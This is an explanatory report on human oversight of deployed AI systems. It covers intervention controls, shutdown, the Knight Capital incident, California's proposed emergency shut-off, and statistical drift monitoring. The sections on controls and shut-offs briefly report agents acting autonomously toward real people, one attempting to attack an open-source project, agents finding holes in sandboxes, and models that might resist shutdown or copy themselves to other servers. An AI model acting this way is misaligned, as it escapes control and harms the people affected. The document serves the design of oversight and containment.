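# Human oversight of AI systems in operation, and how their use can erode human autonomy

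## Overseeing an AI system in use: the basic ideas

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch the system while it works and can correct, stop or undo what it does. The hope is that they will catch problems that testing before release missed. A radiologist who checks a scan marked up by software is overseeing an AI system, as is a driver behind the wheel of a car that steers itself. Engineers have studied this arrangement for decades in aviation and nuclear power. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

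Using an AI system can also change the user. Someone who relies on one at work may lose some of the skill and judgement needed to oversee it, and someone who spends evenings on a social platform may come to want different things because of the content its software selects. Both can happen even when the system works as its makers intended.

### Who takes part

An AI system is in operation when it is in real use, after development and testing. In an invented example, a lender buys a credit model from a software company and uses it to screen 2,000 loan applications a day. The model recommends approval or refusal for each. On average, 2% of its recommendations, or 40 a day, are wrong because the model recommends refusing applicants who would repay or approving applicants who would not.

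The software company is the provider because it develops and supplies the system. The lender is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. A loan officer who reads the recommendation while dealing with a customer is a user. The overseer, here perhaps a senior credit officer, is a person the deployer assigns to monitor the system and intervene when needed. The applicants are affected persons because the system makes recommendations about them, though they may never see the system or know that it exists. On a social platform, the user and the affected person are usually the same, since the system picks posts for the person scrolling.

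"Operator" has a much broader meaning in the AI Act than in everyday speech, where it means the person at the controls. The Act applies the word to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, most of which are companies. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, stays closer to the everyday meaning. It uses "operator" for a trained person with enough authority to override the system.

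### The loop and its layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop of four steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene. The credit officer is monitoring when she notices, for example, that the model has recommended refusing an applicant with a steady income and no missed payments. She then judges how likely the recommendation is to be wrong and how much harm it would do, and decides whether to act (doing nothing is also a decision). If she acts, she may override the model, replacing its output in this case with her own decision. The process resembles the control loop in a thermostat, which reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating and reads the temperature again. The officer also has to look again, because her intervention changes the situation she is watching.

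The loop has at least three layers, which differ in what people watch and how fast they can respond. In real-time oversight, people deal with single outputs before those outputs do harm. In systemic oversight, they review many cases over days or weeks, and their interventions are slower and larger, such as retraining the model or changing how staff work with it. In compliance oversight, they enforce legal and contractual obligations. Gaube and colleagues illustrate the three layers with software that detects bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects the report on one patient. A clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change over time in the system's inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, and a governance committee may restrict the software to certain groups of patients. A compliance officer can use patients' reports to insist on retraining.

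Some faults are visible in only one of these layers. If the lender's 40 wrong recommendations fell mostly on applicants from one district, no single file would show the pattern. A careful officer could miss it for months, but the tally would show it quickly. The tally doesn't help the applicant whom the lender refused this morning, however. So people in different layers have to share information, and someone in one layer may have to ask someone in another for an intervention she can't carry out herself.

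The layers consist of roles, and one person can hold several, as the radiologist does by both using the software and overseeing it. Gaube and colleagues tried out their scheme by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that it would be unclear which of two designated overseers was responsible for what. This is some evidence that the scheme helps an organisation think through its arrangements, but not that it reduces harm.

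### Approving, supervising, reviewing

An overseer can have different roles in an AI system's decisions. She may have to approve each decision before it takes effect, which people often call having a human in the loop. She may instead supervise a system that acts by itself but in which she can step in (a human *on* the loop). Or she may review aggregate results afterwards and change how the system treats later cases.

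If the lender required approval of each decision, someone would review all 40 daily errors, mixed in with 1,960 correct recommendations. Under supervision, the recommendations would take effect unless the officer stepped in, and how many errors she caught would depend on which cases she happened to look at or an alert flagged. A review of 100 files drawn at random would find two errors on average, and the other 38 would stand. The EDPS's main complaint about sampling is that it happens after decisions take effect, and people whose cases fall outside the sample may never get a correction. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as the most consequential kind because a person can still act before the output takes effect.

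Approving everything is not necessarily the safest choice. If the officer accepts a recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even though a person signed it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, makes this a practical danger. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret alone. At the invented lender, a perfect overseer would agree with the model 98% of the time, and an officer who approved everything would agree 100% of the time, so the agreement rate barely distinguishes them. Judging the oversight requires knowing what happened in the cases where the model was wrong.

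### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that a person must meet four conditions to do this reliably: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The EDPS has collected cases in which oversight failed, some involving automation that is not AI, and each condition can be matched to one of these cases.

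Causal power means that the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. The control needed depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that staff can disregard the ranking. A control that only seems to work does not give the overseer causal power. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisors had formal authority to override the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so because they feared scrutiny from above.

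An overseer with a working control also has to know when to use it. This requires epistemic access, which means knowing enough, though not everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what effects they would have. The pilots in the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, knew too little. An automated system on the aircraft could push the nose down unexpectedly, and the EDPS attributes the pilots' difficulty in overriding it partly to limited transparency and inadequate training.

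Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the overseer's ability to decide on any course of action open to her and then carry it out. Exhaustion, drugs, or a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander can take this ability away. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the investigations that the EDPS describes, the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board also found that Uber's design did too little to keep the driver attentive. Her inattention could be seen as a loss of self-control or as a lack of commitment to the task, and Sterz and colleagues allow both readings of the carelessness that develops around reliable automation.

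The Australian scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2016 to 2019, is a clearer example of overseers lacking fitting intentions. It compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and, according to the EDPS, in theory had the power and understanding to stop the wrong ones. Many processed them without proper review because management's targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. An overseer's bad intentions can therefore come from her employer rather than her own character.

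Real cases seldom involve only one condition. The Polish advisors also had heavy workloads and little training, so they might have missed errors even if they had been free to act on them. The definitions also overlap. Sterz and colleagues list self-control, but the EDPS's summary of their work lists "agency" instead and explains it as the ability to override the system when appropriate, which is close to causal power. The conditions work best as a checklist for finding what is missing. Each can be partly met, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

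According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens, and an effective overseer is a responsible person who also has fitting intentions. An organisation therefore cannot make someone responsible merely by giving her the title of overseer. If she lacks the power or the information, the title mostly determines who will be blamed.

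Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by its results, calling it effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. The least demanding form is a handover, in which a person takes control when the system fails. Detecting errors is harder. The most demanding form is to override only the wrong outputs, so that the person and system together do better than either would alone. If the credit officer, meaning to help, corrected all 40 errors but also overturned 60 sound recommendations, the lender would end the day with 60 wrong decisions instead of 40.

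### Human autonomy

"Autonomy" means different things when engineers apply it to machines and when philosophers apply it to people. For an AI agent, a system that takes actions through tools to complete a task, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as "the extent to which an AI agent is designed to operate without user involvement". Developers choose this level and can raise or lower it. Human autonomy is self-government. More machine autonomy does not automatically mean less human autonomy. A lift can run all day without an attendant and without reducing its passengers' self-government. A risk score can strongly influence the judgement of the person who reads it, even when that person makes the final decision.

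Everything people do is a response to circumstances they did not choose, so self-government must be compatible with some influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes the problem as distinguishing influences that merely enter into a person's decision from those that undermine her authority over it. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction undermine this authority, but disagree about why. Coherentists hold that a person governs herself when her motive fits her own view of what she is doing, for instance when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. Others require that her motives respond to the actual reasons for and against the action, or that she can examine and revise her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires. Incompatibilists hold that nobody governs herself if causes beyond her control fully determine what she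 does.

These disagreements affect how we judge, for example, a person who scrolls through a feed for three hours every evening and does not mind. A strict coherentist would call her autonomous, just as he would an addict who does not object to the addiction. If autonomy requires responsiveness to reasons, her autonomy depends on whether she would put the phone down when she had good reason to. Incompatibilism is of little help here because it does not distinguish the feed from any other cause.

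A narrower dispute is whether autonomy includes having options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) separates autonomy, which concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires behind an act, from freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraint. Prunkl's *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2023) includes elements of both in autonomy: authenticity, which requires that a person's beliefs and values are not the product of manipulation or distortion, and agency, which requires that the person can act on them and has meaningful options. This wider concept suits the study of AI better, because a system can leave a person's values unchanged and still remove the options needed to act on them. Human autonomy, then, is a person's capacity to form their own aims and judgements and to act on them, free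 of manipulation.

An AI system can erode the autonomy of both the person overseeing it and the person affected by the decision. The Hertie School's *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem* gives the example of risk scores in criminal courts. Judges may feel pressure to conform to the score, and defendants face a judgement based partly on how other people with similar profiles behaved. The lender's credit officer is in the judge's position, and the applicant is in the defendant's. The overseer's autonomy is threatened partly by that pressure and partly by what Prunkl calls loss of competence, which may follow when people routinely hand decisions to a system. The affected person may lose opportunities because of a decision they had no part in.

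The platform user's case is harder to observe because it concerns authenticity. One risk Prunkl lists is adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want what is on offer, and she suggests that recommendation algorithms may cause it. Researchers cannot tell from clicks and viewing time whether this has happened, since a person who freely changed her mind and one whom the system steered may click on the same things. Prunkl draws on a test from the philosopher John Christman, under which a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after critical reflection. To apply it, researchers would have to let users reflect and then ask whether they endorse what they chose.

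## The controls through which people can intervene

An overseer can act only at an intervention point, a place in the system's operation where a person can block, change, stop or undo what it does. One action may pass through as many as nine of these points, from the permissions a deployer sets before the system starts work to the appeal an affected person makes months later. To illustrate all nine, suppose the invented lender adds an AI agent to its credit model. The agent writes to applicants and sends the money once the lender has approved a loan.

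### Before the action

The first control is a limit on what the system can access. The deployer sets this limit in advance, mostly through the accounts and access keys it gives the system, and the limit takes effect whenever the system tries to exceed it. If the agent's bank access lets it pay only the accounts listed in signed loan agreements, any other payment fails, even when nobody is watching.

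The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on computer security, relied heavily on such limits in its interim advice on AI agents of 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommended giving each agent its own identity and only the credentials its task requires, set to expire quickly where possible. For riskier uses, it recommended a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other systems, with network connections blocked by default. The advice followed a government-backed assessment in July. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that researchers in that assessment identified 19 instances, across 10 evaluation runs, of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations. In the most serious instance, an agent tried and failed to attack an open-source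 software project.

Permissions often fail because they are too wide. Staff may grant broad access to get a trial running and never narrow it. The NCSC warned that an agent may also find a hole in its sandbox. An agent permitted to pay a borrower can still pay her twice. A deployer can avoid these problems by not using an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote, advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including eliminating low-value processes.

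An approval step holds an action until a person approves it. The deployer chooses beforehand which kinds of action need approval, such as any payment above $10,000, and the approver is someone with authority over that kind of decision. If she refuses, the action is blocked and the case goes to a colleague or back to the agent with a correction. The deployer also has to decide what happens if she doesn't answer. The request could lapse after an hour, which would delay the payment, or the payment could go ahead, which would treat her absence as approval.

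Automation bias weakens approval, but approval can also fail for simpler reasons. The approver's screen may show a name and an amount but not the loan agreement, so she has nothing to check them against. Or the agent may send $30,000 as four payments of $7,500, each below the amount that requires her approval.

### While the system works

A pause stops the system temporarily without losing its work so far. The overseer uses it to take a closer look after an alert or when she notices something odd on the screen. She can then let the system continue, give it a different instruction, or pass the case to someone who knows more. Gaube and colleagues count flagging a case and escalating it as interventions in their own right. Both are useful when an overseer suspects an error but cannot yet prove it.

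Pausing depends on the lender's officer being fast enough. The NCSC noted in earlier guidance that problems are harder to spot when actions happen faster than people can review them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. By the time the officer has read about one strange payment, the agent may have made ten more. A pause can also interrupt a task halfway through, for example after the agent has told an applicant that the money is coming but before it has sent it.

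An override is narrower because it replaces one output and leaves the system running. At the lender, a credit officer who disagrees with a refusal records an approval instead, along with her reason. Her decision has to reach every place where the model's output has an effect. If a refusal letter went out automatically before the override, the file shows an approval but the applicant still believes the loan was refused. If the model rescores all open applications overnight, the new score may overwrite her decision. An override also doesn't change the model, so the next similar applicant gets the same wrong recommendation unless someone collects the overrides and looks for a pattern.

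Some systems act too fast for people to intervene while they run, so people have to decide on limits in advance. A rate limit caps how many actions the system can take in a given time. An automatic cut-off halts it when some measured quantity passes a threshold. Engineers or risk managers set both, and nobody needs to be present when they take effect. These controls are useful mainly because they limit the damage. The most money a system that makes payments can misdirect is roughly the number of payments it can make per minute, times the largest payment allowed, times the minutes until someone stops it. An agent that can send at most 20 payments an hour of at most $25,000 each can misdirect no more than $375,000 in 45 minutes. If it could send ten a second, the figure would be $675 million.

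These limits can fail even when they work as written. A cap of 20 payments an hour on each copy of the agent allows 100 an hour if the lender runs five copies. A cap on the number of payments does little if one payment can be very large. Some limits only produce a warning.

When a cut-off halts the system, or a case falls outside what it can handle, an operations manager can keep the work going with a fallback, which moves it to a simpler system or to people. The lender might approve small loans to existing customers by a fixed rule and give everything else to staff. The usual weakness is capacity. If a person needs 20 minutes for each application, handling all 2,000 by hand would take about 83 people working eight-hour days. The fallback may also share the fault that caused the halt, for instance if the fixed rule uses the same corrupted income data as the model.

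### Stopping the whole system

A full stop ends all of the system's activity. The overseer, an engineer or the provider may hold the control, and a cut-off can also trigger the stop. People use it when they know that something is badly wrong but don't yet know what, so it has to work without a diagnosis.

Halting a system can do harm. A self-driving car that switches off in the fast lane of a motorway is more dangerous than one that carries on to the hard shoulder. An insulin pump that stops delivering may endanger the patient, so a sensibly designed pump returns to a fixed dose that a doctor set in advance. Designers must therefore choose a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm and someone else can take over its task. Article 14 of the AI Act also asks for a stop that ends in a safe state. For the lender's agent, this could mean that it starts no new payments, finishes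 recording those it has made, and leaves staff a list of the borrowers still waiting.

Even a clean halt does not recall instructions that the agent has already sent. Say the officer stops it at 10:02, and in the previous two minutes it sent the bank 12 payment instructions. The bank has completed seven and queued the other five. Ending the agent's program does not reverse the seven or cancel the five. Staff have to cancel the queued payments at the bank, check the completed ones, and ask anyone who received money by mistake to return it. An opinion piece in Gulf News uses a similar hypothetical case to warn that a quiet dashboard can make a problem seem over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

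Restarting the agent is also risky. If it was stopped after paying a borrower but before recording the payment, the loan still looks as if it hasn't been paid out, and the agent may pay it again. Staff need to compare the bank's records with the lender's before restarting it. Gulf News recommends that businesses agree before an incident who may stop the system and who may approve a restart.

Stopping an AI agent also means stopping every copy of it. An agent is typically a program that sends text to a model, often on the provider's computers, and carries out what comes back. A deployer may run several such programs at once, and server software commonly restarts a program that ends unexpectedly, so killing one process may achieve very little. This is why the NCSC advised organisations to be able to restrict an agent's network access and its communication with the model's infrastructure, as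 well as halt its activity. Blocking access to the model prevents every copy from getting its next step, while blocking network access prevents them from acting on the steps they already have. Withdrawing the agent's credentials at the bank also blocks payments from every copy that uses them, wherever it runs.

After an agent is shut down, other services may carry on with work it gave them, such as sending emails it scheduled for the next morning. The deployer can stop this work only if it knows about it, so it needs a current list of everything the agent can reach. Some copies of the model may also be beyond the deployer's control. A lender, for example, can shut down its own agent but not another company's agent that uses the same model.

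### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost control of a program that sent share orders to stock markets. The program was conventional software, not AI, but any fast automated system would be similarly hard to halt. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had installed new code over the preceding days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on an abandoned function, and that function was still on the eighth server. The function had originally counted shares so that it would stop once it had filled a customer's order. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counting elsewhere in the program without retesting the function, so it now kept sending orders even after the customer's order was filled.

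Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the order program and an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. After the opening, 212 customer orders set off more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Staff tried to find the fault while the program kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function there as well. Knight lost more than $460 million.

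Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected trades its systems could not match to a customer's order, but had not connected that limit to any automatic control over the firm's total exposure. The positions grew to more than $6 billion. Staff also had no set procedure for such an incident. A rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards would have cost the firm some business that morning, though probably far less than it lost.

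### Emergency shut-offs for the most advanced models

California is considering an emergency shut-off for AI that a state government could order. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order giving officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. They were to consider requiring developers of powerful "frontier" models to build a shut-off, but the order itself did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar requirement, SB 1047, in 2024. The new proposal also included ongoing checks by an independent organisation that the shut-off worked, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

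The recommendations followed in November. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the state's power as intended for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system.

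Under California's proposal, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control before they could intervene, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. Their order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The proposal is not yet law, but legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

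Such an order might not stop a model. According to Al Bayan's Arabic-language account, *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the recommendations would have companies plan shutdowns with the cloud providers that run their models, and independent specialists test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The account adds that the state's experts acknowledge how difficult it is to disable models already running on independent servers.

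Cutting the electricity would be a poor substitute. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that US authorities could not lawfully do it fast enough. The authorities might not be able to locate the hardware, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power. The paper, written three weeks before California published its recommendations, also criticises existing proposals for covering who should decide on a shutdown but neglecting how to carry it out. The planned tests and the work with cloud providers partly address that criticism.

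An order against a widely used model would also simultaneously halt the work of every deployer that relied on it. The lender would need its fallback that day, even if its own agent had been working properly.

### After the action

Reversal restores the situation that existed before the action, as when staff cancel a queued payment or put back a customer's old address. Correction repairs the effects with a new action, such as a refund or an apology. Either can start from an alert, a later review or a complaint. The staff responsible for the records usually carry out the reversal or correction, but once a payment is complete, the lender depends on its bank and the recipient. Staff also need a log of what the system did and what the records contained beforehand, because they cannot restore an old address if the agent overwrote it without saving it.

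An error becomes harder to reverse as other people act on it. A lender that wrongly refused someone in March can approve her in May, but by then she may have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere. Correcting the lender's record does not refund any extra interest she paid, and if the lender shared the refusal with a credit agency, the agency's record needs correcting too.

An appeal lets the affected person start a review. Someone at the lender, preferably not the officer who made the first decision, reexamines the case and can change the outcome. This can catch errors that no one at the lender noticed, because the applicant knows things that aren't in the file. But she has to know that a decision was made and have time to challenge it. The reviewer may also see the same score as the first officer and defer to it for the same reasons.

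Appeals also give a biased sample of a system's errors. If 25 of the model's 40 daily errors are wrongful refusals, and one in five of those applicants appeals, the lender hears about five errors. It hears about none of the 15 wrongful approvals, since people don't appeal against getting a loan. A low number of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate.

### Matching controls to actions

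Using all nine controls on every action would make most systems pointless. Which controls to use can depend on four properties of the action: how severe the harm could be, whether people can reverse it, how fast the system acts, and how often. If one wrong action could do severe, irreversible harm, a person should approve it first. If an action is easy to reverse, people can check it afterwards, as long as they do so before others act on it. If the system acts faster or more often than people can check, automatic limits should cap the harm that could build up before someone stops the system. If an action affects people outside the organisation, they should also be able to appeal.

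When a system's actions have severe, irreversible effects and are too numerous for people to approve, the deployer has to slow the system down, narrow its permissions or keep the task manual. This rule is based on how controls fail, not on a trial that compared deployers with and without it. The six agencies take a similar view in a passage quoted by ASIS International, which puts "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains". Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* reports that the NCSC's earlier guidance was more direct, saying that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

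Applied to three actions at the lender, and assuming that the model recommends 600 refusals a day, it starts from these properties:

| Action | Possible harm | Can people reverse it? | Speed and volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an email | A few wasted minutes | Yes, until someone sends it | Seconds each, hundreds a day |
| Refusing a loan | An applicant loses a home she could have afforded | Partly: the lender can reopen the file, but the home may be gone | 600 a day, with hours to spare for each |
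| Sending a payment | The lender loses the whole sum | Easily only until the bank completes it | Seconds each, possibly thousands an hour |

An agent that only drafts emails needs little more than a limit on which customer files it can read, because its user sees each draft before it goes anywhere and can delete it. If the agent can send emails without asking, it needs tighter controls, because a message containing another customer's details does harm once someone reads it.

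The rule suggests requiring a person's approval for refusals, so an officer should review each of the 600 files and decide before the letter goes out. She should have the authority to disagree with the system, and the applicant should be able to appeal. Wrongful approvals mostly cost the lender money, though they can also leave a borrower with debts she can't repay. For approvals, the lender might check large loans individually and only a sample of the small ones.

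Payments need the most layers of control. The agent should be able to pay only the account in the loan agreement, a person should approve large sums, and limits should cap the number and total value of payments. The lender could also hold each payment for 30 minutes before releasing it to the bank, which gives staff time to cancel a wrong payment that they could not reverse after its release.

These controls also have drawbacks. At ten minutes each, deciding 600 refusals a day takes 100 hours, the work of about 13 full-time staff, and every applicant waits longer, including those whom the lender will eventually approve. A stop can also be a mistake. If a false alarm halts the payment agent on a Friday afternoon, a borrower due to complete a house purchase that day may lose the house. Suppose a needless stop costs $20,000 in late payments, while letting a real fault run would cost $180,000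 more than stopping it. Stopping is then worthwhile on average whenever the chance of a real fault is above 10%, so up to nine in ten justified stops could prove unnecessary.

Someone also has to decide what the system should do while people investigate an alert. According to Gulf News, OpenAI says that for its most severe monitoring alerts, the relevant activity should pause unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Pausing when responders are still unsure suits a research experiment, where an unnecessary pause mainly wastes time. An insulin pump would need a safe dose to return to before the same rule could suit it.

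## Setting thresholds and measuring deviation

An alert or an automatic cut-off works only if people have decided beforehand what to measure and how large a change matters. It triggers when the system's current behaviour differs from a baseline by more than a set threshold. The baseline is the system's measured behaviour when it works acceptably.

### What people can measure, and when

Information about the invented lender's credit model arrives at very different speeds:

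| Quantity | Example | When the lender has it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Applicants' incomes, share of blank fields | At once |
| Outputs | Share of applicants the model recommends refusing | At once |
| Confidence | Share of scores close to the line between approval and refusal | At once |
| Overrides | Share of recommendations that officers replace | The same day |
| Errors found by audit | Mistakes a second officer finds in files drawn at random | After a day or more |
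| Complaints and appeals | Applicants who contest a refusal | After weeks |
| Harm | Missed payments, families who lost a home | After months or years, if ever |

The earliest measurements are weak evidence of whether the recommendations are right. If the model starts recommending refusal for 40% of applicants instead of 30%, it may have developed a fault, or poorer people may have applied that week. The lender cares most about harm, but can measure it only late and incompletely. A borrower who should have been refused may default within a year or two, but the lender never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid.

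Audits fill part of this gap. The auditor doesn't know what will happen either, so an "error" in an audit means that a second officer with more time and fuller records would have decided differently. The calculations below assume that the auditor is always right. Random audits matter more when nobody routinely reads the outputs. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that software has cleared as normal, because the usual comparison between readers is lost and hospitals report few incidents with medical devices.

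Deployers can measure human oversight as well as the model's performance. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends tracking the number of alerts and how long users take to respond, alongside error rates and results by subgroup. Many deployers may track none of this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after release.

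### Choosing a baseline

The baseline should come from the deployer's own cases. Suppose the lender audits 200 files a day for 30 days while the model seems to be working well, and finds 120 errors in 6,000 files. The baseline is then 2%, but with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.65% and 2.35%. This uncertainty affects every threshold based on the baseline.

Deciding what is "acceptable" is also a judgement. At the lender, a 2% baseline means 40 wrong recommendations a day, and alarms based on that baseline are not designed to flag them. A moving baseline can hide even more errors. If the lender recalculated it every month from the previous month's audits, the error rate could climb from 2% to 4% over a year with few more alarms than chance would produce.

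### A control chart for the daily audit

A control chart plots each day's error rate against a fixed limit. For a proportion, the usual upper limit is

upper limit = p₀ + 3 × √( p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n )

where p₀ is the baseline error rate and n is the number of cases in each audit. The square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of the daily variation that chance produces when auditors see only n cases. With p₀ = 0.02 and n = 200, the standard deviation is 0.0099 and the limit is 0.0497, just under 5%. Nine errors in 200 make 4.5% and ten make 5%, so ten errors trigger an alarm.

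Suppose a fault doubles the error rate to 4%. The average audit then finds eight errors, fewer than the ten that trigger an alarm. Under the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count, the chance of finding ten or more is 28%. The lender waits an average of 1 / 0.28, or about 3.6, days for an alarm. The fault adds 40 wrong recommendations a day, so roughly 140 get through in that time. One in ten such faults would run for more than a week before an alarm.

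The chart also raises false alarms. At the 2% baseline, the exact chance of ten or more errors in a day is 0.75%, or one false alarm in 134 days. If the true baseline is 2.35%, the lender gets one every 48 days. Textbooks often put the chance of exceeding a three-standard-deviation limit at about 0.13%, or one false alarm in about 740 days, but that figure assumes a symmetrical bell curve, and the distribution of counts this small is lopsided.

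Moving the limit exchanges false alarms for delay:

| Errors that trigger an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling | Extra wrong recommendations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 days | 1.8 days | 73 |
| 10 | 134 days | 3.6 days | 142 |
| 12 | 1,270 days | 9.3 days | 372 |

The best row depends on how much work it takes to investigate a false alarm, how much harm a wrong recommendation does, and how often real faults occur. If the error rate doubles once a year and the auditors work every day, a limit of ten gives about 2.7 false alarms for each real one.

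This problem is worse when faults are rare, and it also affects warnings about single cases. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Five other models examine the same scan, and the monitor treats disagreement between them and the software as a sign of low confidence. The hospital can therefore use it without knowing the correct diagnosis or having access to the software's inner workings. In a test on nearly 3,000 scans, warnings improved accuracy whenever the software had reported a bleed, but when it had reported none and bleeds were rare, the false alarms often outweighed the gains.

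A larger audit reduces false alarms and delay but costs more. If the lender audited 400 files a day, the limit would be 17 errors under the same formula, and a doubling would take about 2.3 days to detect. At ten minutes a file, auditing the extra 200 would take about four more full-time staff. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, lists balancing cost, sampling and thoroughness as an open problem. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%.

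Subgroups are even harder to monitor. If one district supplies 5% of applicants, the daily audit includes about ten of its files. The formula sets the alarm at two errors, and a doubling of the district's error rate takes about 17 days to detect. With 20 such districts, each with its own chart, the lender would also get about one false alarm every three days. It could audit more files from districts it is worried about, or add up each district's results over several weeks.

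### Adding up small excesses

A control chart treats each day separately, so auditors could find eight or nine errors a day for a week without an alarm. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward:

Sₜ = max( 0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k ), with an alarm when Sₜ ≥ h

Here xₜ is the number of errors found on day t, Sₜ is the running total after that day, k is a daily allowance, and h is the threshold. The total starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a run of days with few errors doesn't offset later days with many. People usually set k roughly halfway between the count expected at baseline and the count they want to detect. At the lender these counts are 4 and 8, so k is 6.

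If the auditors find eight, seven and eight errors on three successive days, the control chart does not signal an alarm. But the running total rises to 2, 3 and then 5, so with h = 5 the lender gets an alarm on the third day.

With h = 5, false alarms come about every 190 days, and a doubling takes 3.1 days to detect if the total stood at zero when the fault began. About 120 extra wrong recommendations go through before the alarm, compared with 140 on the control chart. With h = 6, detection takes 3.6 days, the same as on the control chart, but false alarms come only about every 420 days.

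The cumulative sum's advantage over the control chart is larger for smaller rises in the error rate. If the rate goes from 2% to 3%, the control chart takes 12.4 days on average to give an alarm, and the cumulative sum with h = 5 takes 9.5. For a jump to 10%, the choice hardly matters, since either chart would almost certainly give an alarm on the first day.

The method can be used on any quantity that arrives in sequence. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applied it to sensitivity, the share of actual cancers that the software finds, in batches of 1,000 cases. The method quickly detected simulated lasting drops in sensitivity.

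### When the applicants change

Audit results take at least a day and cost staff time, while the lender already has every applicant's data. One common measure of change in such data is the population stability index, or PSI:

PSI = Σᵢ ( aᵢ − bᵢ ) × ln( aᵢ / bᵢ )

To calculate the index, an analyst divides a quantity such as income into bands. For each band i, bᵢ is the share of cases at baseline and aᵢ is the share now. The symbol ln is the natural logarithm, and Σᵢ is the sum over all bands. The index is zero if no share has changed.

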